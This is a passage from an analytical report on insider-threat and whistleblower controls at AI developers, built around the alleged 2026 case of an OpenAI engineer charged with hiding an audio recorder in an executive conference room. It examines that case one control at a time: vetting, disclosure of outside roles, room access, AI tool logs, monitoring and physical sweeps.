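Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, could indirectly weaken California's protection. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Without those duties, employees would have fewer violations to report. A revised version would override only state laws that are less strict, but Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that the bill's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

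#### Confidentiality agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making reports that the law protects. A federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

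These protections don't extend to telling the public. An employee who gives a journalist or an outside researcher the details of a security flaw can still face dismissal or a lawsuit, even if the warning is correct and the company has ignored it. Some limit is reasonable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps thieves. A developer can make publication less tempting by naming an independent person outside the company whom employees may warn instead. It can also promise contractors and visa holders the same protection as everyone else.

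### Legal protection for the accused

An employee under suspicion has few rights. Most private employment in California is "at will", so a company can dismiss someone without proving misconduct, unless the reason is illegal, such as the person's national origin. Federal law restricts private employers' use of lie detector tests. If an outside investigator's report leads to a dismissal, the employer must give the person a summary of the report but need not name the sources.

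Company policy therefore has to provide most of the accused employee's protection. The company should tell the employee the substance of the accusation before making any lasting decision, unless doing so would let them destroy evidence or endanger someone. It should also give them time to answer and let them bring their own lawyer, since the company's lawyer represents the company.

An anonymous witness makes this harder, because the accused can't question someone whose name they don't know. The group can protect the witness by disclosing the evidence without the name, and protect the accused by never dismissing anyone on an anonymous report alone. It should punish someone for a false report only if they knew it was false. If it punished honest mistakes, people would wait until they were certain, and by then the files might be gone.

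## The OpenAI recording case, checked against each control

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. They say he hid a recorder in a conference room where the company's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. No court has tested the evidence, but the filings describe the alleged preparations and OpenAI's response in enough detail to compare them with the controls a developer might use.

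### What prosecutors say happened

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and became a US permanent resident in 2020. OpenAI hired him for its product team in July 2025.

The alleged preparations began about a year later. Between 17 August and 16 September 2026, he asked an AI productivity tool where outside partners met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room had that day, according to an account of the complaint in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. He also asked about building addresses, calendars and the locations of "leadership and exec" meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*.

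From 24 to 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, add Wi-Fi and encrypt a memory card. Some prompts on 27 and 28 September contained details of the recorder that OpenAI later found, including its MAC address, a code that identifies a device on a network.

OpenAI's security team found the recorder on 30 September. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the room's television. The company concluded the recorder had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, business deals and dealings with governments.

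The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card. Amazon sells the model for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and was designed to evade detection. OpenAI's description could be accurate despite the low price, because a hobbyist's board can run carefully written software.

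The room had no camera in September, though cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it several times. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera, which filmed him on 5 October entering the room and looking behind the television. Later that day staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room. It contained his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

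### The case in court

When the court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, senior officials went well beyond the charge in describing the case. Attorney General Todd Blanche referred to an alleged attempt by a Saudi national "to steal sensitive communications", according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint doesn't explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

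On 18 October prosecutors alleged that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

In the same filing, prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also said that more serious charges might follow.

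Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October because of a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court. Prosecutors had pointed out that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. They also cited Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer who left the country before prosecutors could charge him. The Saudi consulate had offered to work with a bail bond company to help fund Alfozan's release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarised a report in *WIRED*. Prosecutors used the offer as evidence that he could afford to flee.

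In mid-November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. On 24 November Tse changed his mind and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, remarking that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan had to put up half the money, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must also wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in northern California.

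The next day, prosecutors sought to reverse that order. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, still gave him a reason to leave, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer replied that he was complying with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The defence also plans to request a later trial date.

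#### What the recordings could prove

At the November hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. This may be the strongest evidence made public so far. OpenAI had recovered no files from the memory card in the hidden recorder, so until then there was no public sign that anyone had recorded a meeting.

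The hidden recorder was in place for only about two days. Dozens of recordings could have come from that period if the software split each meeting into short files. Otherwise, some of them came from other rooms or earlier dates. It is also unclear from the number whether Alfozan was present, which matters because federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, although California law is stricter.

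The charge covers "endeavoring to use" a device, so prosecutors don't need to prove that the hidden recorder worked or identify who would have listened.

Parker also said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This need not contradict the prosecutors' earlier statement, because engineers routinely have their employer's trade secrets for work without having stolen them. The material would be much more incriminating if it were on a private computer or concerned projects he didn't work on.

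#### The defence

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He said he would investigate what had happened, who was responsible and why, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026). He stressed that a person's birthplace "is not evidence of anything" and that prosecutors had charged his client under a recording law, not with theft or acting as a foreign agent.

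Pernik also said that Alfozan had booked the flight to Riyadh in advance and had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. The interview is some evidence that he meant to return, but it doesn't prove it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), David Rizk, who later took over the defence, argued that investigators had "found no new evidence" for the theories about trade secrets and Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that he was assuming, without support, that their investigation had finished. Rizk expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

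#### Where reports differ

The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives a different arrest date than the Justice Department does, and Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* gives an earlier dismissal date than OpenAI does.

| Detail | Versions | Which to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 8 October in The National's later report; 9 October in the Justice Department's announcement | 9 October |
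| Dismissal | September in Hindustan Times; the day of the arrest, according to OpenAI | The day of the arrest |
| Times he appeared near the room in September | Eight in Kikar HaShabbat; "nearly a dozen" in The Korea Times | Uncertain, but several |
| Footage from 5 October | A KQED caption has him planting the recorder; the complaint has him checking behind the television | Checking, because OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier |
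| His wife's flight | The Straits Times has her leaving on 10 October with tickets from a Saudi military official; Bot Mutiny has Saudi-bought tickets for a later date and an earlier departure | She left soon after the arrest, but it is unclear who paid for the flight she took |

### The controls before the discovery

#### Vetting

A hiring check would have found a strong and largely verifiable career. It could also have found that RAED Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm, had named Alfozan a venture partner in 2023, since the firm announced this on its website. That role wouldn't have justified rejecting him, because many engineers advise investors.

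The messages with the Saudi royal are a harder test. Prosecutors date them to "throughout 2025 and 2026", so they may have begun before OpenAI hired him in July 2025. If so, a question about contacts with foreign governments might have revealed them, although an applicant could honestly think a royal acquaintance wasn't a government contact. Neither OpenAI's questions to him nor his answers are public.

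In an Arabic podcast about careers, he said he hoped to gain experience in the United States and then return to Saudi Arabia. He said Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had given him that advice during a visit to the Bay Area in 2016. Many people who work abroad have the same plan, so a vetting officer who treated it as a warning sign would suspect many honest staff.

#### Disclosure of outside roles

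Alfozan's position at RAED clearly called for disclosure, because the firm invests in start-ups whose value OpenAI's plans could affect. He had also talked about forming a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area to advise companies in Saudi Arabia. A developer that knew about both could have asked what advice he was giving and kept him out of any dealings with Saudi investors.

It isn't publicly known whether he declared the RAED position, or whether he was still active there in 2026. If he declared it and OpenAI approved it, the disclosure rule worked as intended but gave no warning of a hidden recorder. If he concealed it, OpenAI could have found it by searching for his name.

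The recruitment messages were harder to find because they were on his private phone. An employer can require staff to report approaches from foreign governments, but few people tell their employer about a job offer they are considering. More people might follow a rule that covered only offers from governments, royal families and state-owned companies, because they would have less to report.

#### Access to the room

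Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. But restricting bookings doesn't lock the door, and he was able to walk in on 5 October.

If the door had a badge reader limited to the people who used the room, he would have needed to borrow a badge or follow someone in. The reader would also have logged the badges used around 28 September. There is no public account of whether the door had one, or of how he allegedly got in on 28 September. His entry on 5 October is weaker evidence of a poor lock, since OpenAI may have left the room accessible to see who came back for the recorder.

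The television's USB port made the recorder easier to hide because it could supply power for as long as the television was plugged in. Blocking unused ports would cost almost nothing and would force a spy to use a battery and come back to charge or replace it, which gives staff more chances to notice.

#### The AI tool's permissions and logs

The first alleged queries came six weeks before somebody installed the recorder, so the tool's logs were, in principle, the earliest warning. They helped afterwards, when investigators could use them to reconstruct what he had asked and when.

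Those queries would have been much harder to pick out in August. New staff, event planners and anyone hosting a visitor might ask about room sizes and building addresses. It is more unusual for an engineer to request a list of one room's meetings that day when he wasn't invited to any of them. A developer could flag that request if it came with repeated questions about where executives meet. According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, which makes the pattern more specific.

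The public accounts describe his questions to the tool but not its answers. If the tool blocked him from seeing executives' calendars, its permissions worked and he found the room some other way. If it listed the meetings, the permissions were too broad, and OpenAI could fix this without monitoring anyone. It also isn't clear whether the queries set off an alert before 30 September.

#### Monitoring

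Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several days in September, but nobody would normally search office corridor footage for someone walking past a room. The sightings became useful once the security team knew which room and days to check. Their value still depends on how often his colleagues walked past the same door and whether his desk was nearby.

OpenAI could not ordinarily have seen much of the other evidence, including his WhatsApp messages, though the chatbot prompts may be an exception. OpenAI said it used its models to understand the device and "where it had come from", and to identify the employee who had planted it. It could have done this by searching chatbot records for the recorder's MAC address, but only if the account was with ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot. The complaint doesn't name the service.

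If OpenAI did search this way, few other companies could do the same, because most employers don't run a chatbot that their employees' families use. The search would also raise a privacy question, because the account was linked to his wife, who was a customer, not an employee.

#### Warnings from colleagues

The assistants who booked the room and prepared it for meetings were probably the people most likely to notice something. They would have known who belonged there and might have wondered why a product engineer kept appearing outside. Public information doesn't establish whether they or any other colleague reported him. The earlier staff complaints at OpenAI were about its systems, so they aren't evidence that anyone did.

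A developer could make such reports easier by telling assistants that they may ask people of any rank what they are doing in an executive meeting room. The question is less awkward if everybody expects it.

### Finding the recorder and responding

#### The search

A physical search was the only control that clearly worked. The security team found the recorder while sweeping the room, according to The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, which cited OpenAI. If OpenAI's dates are right, the recorder had been there for about two days.

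OpenAI may have been lucky. If a company searches a room once every 30 days, a recorder planted on a random day stays there for about 15 days on average, and the chance of finding it within two days is about 7%. A weekly search raises that chance to about 29%. There is no public information on how often OpenAI searched the room or whether something prompted this search.

Staff found the second recorder only because Alfozan left his bag unattended. A search of empty rooms would have missed the recorder while he was carrying it, and would also miss a phone recording from somebody's pocket. For the most sensitive meetings, a developer can ask everyone to leave phones, watches and laptops outside.

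If some of the 540 recordings are of meetings that took place before 28 September, either OpenAI's searches missed an earlier device or somebody made the recordings in a way that a search couldn't detect.

#### Nine days between discovery and arrest

After identifying Alfozan, OpenAI installed a camera, called the FBI and gradually reduced his access instead of confronting him immediately. It fired him only on the day of his arrest. Waiting gave prosecutors footage of him looking behind the television, which is much stronger evidence than footage of him in a corridor.

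Waiting also left a suspected spy in the building with a second recorder. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to hide more recorders in the office. The risk was acceptable only if executives held their sensitive conversations elsewhere and investigators watched him closely, and neither has been publicly confirmed. Reducing his access gradually made sense as a way to keep the inquiry secret, because an engineer who suddenly loses every account knows something is wrong. But any access to valuable files would have needed to end first.

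The decision to involve the FBI early looks right. Alzabarah flew out the morning after Twitter confronted him, and OpenAI had only a few more days before Alfozan's flight.

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That reassurance doesn't cover spoken plans, research notes or documents about executives' travel, which are closer to what he allegedly wanted. OpenAI made the statement in October, before Parker told the court about the recordings and the trade-secret material.

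### Why controls on weights and code don't protect speech

Even if OpenAI had kept its weights behind two-person authorisation and strict egress limits, and its research code in well-run compartments, a recorder behind the television would have worked just as well. The executives in the room were already allowed to know what they were discussing, and a recorder within earshot could pick up whatever they said.

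An egress limit is also much too high to stop a recording. Uncompressed speech clear enough to transcribe takes up about 115 megabytes an hour (16,000 samples a second at 2 bytes each). Eight hours of meetings would come to about 0.9 gigabytes, within RAND's suggested monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher. In practice, the audio wouldn't pass through the protected network. A spy could take away the memory card (a 32-gigabyte card would hold about 280 hours) or send the audio to a phone over Wi-Fi.

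The controls that apply to speech are mostly old-fashioned, such as locked rooms, blocked ports, searches at irregular times and shorter guest lists. They cost little compared with rebuilding a research network, but a developer may still neglect them if most of its security team works on protecting computers.

### What one case can't prove

The case involves one defendant, so even a conviction wouldn't show how likely Saudi citizens are to betray an employer. An estimate would require the number of Saudi citizens at AI developers, the number of them who had done something similar, and the same figures for everyone else. Nobody outside the companies has those figures. Politicians could still easily use the case to argue for keeping foreign staff out of sensitive work.

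Prosecutors have cited Alfozan's Saudi ties mainly to argue that he might flee. The ties are relevant because someone with a job offer and powerful friends in a country without an extradition treaty has somewhere to go. They would help prove a motive only if other evidence connected them to the recorder. In November, prosecutors knew of no evidence that he had acted for a foreign government.

The case is also a poor guide to how common hidden recorders are at AI developers. The public knows about this one because OpenAI searched the room and called the FBI. A company that never searches its meeting rooms will find no recorders and will look safer than OpenAI. Developers could give a better idea of the risk by reporting how many searches they do each year and how many find something, to a regulator if not to the public.
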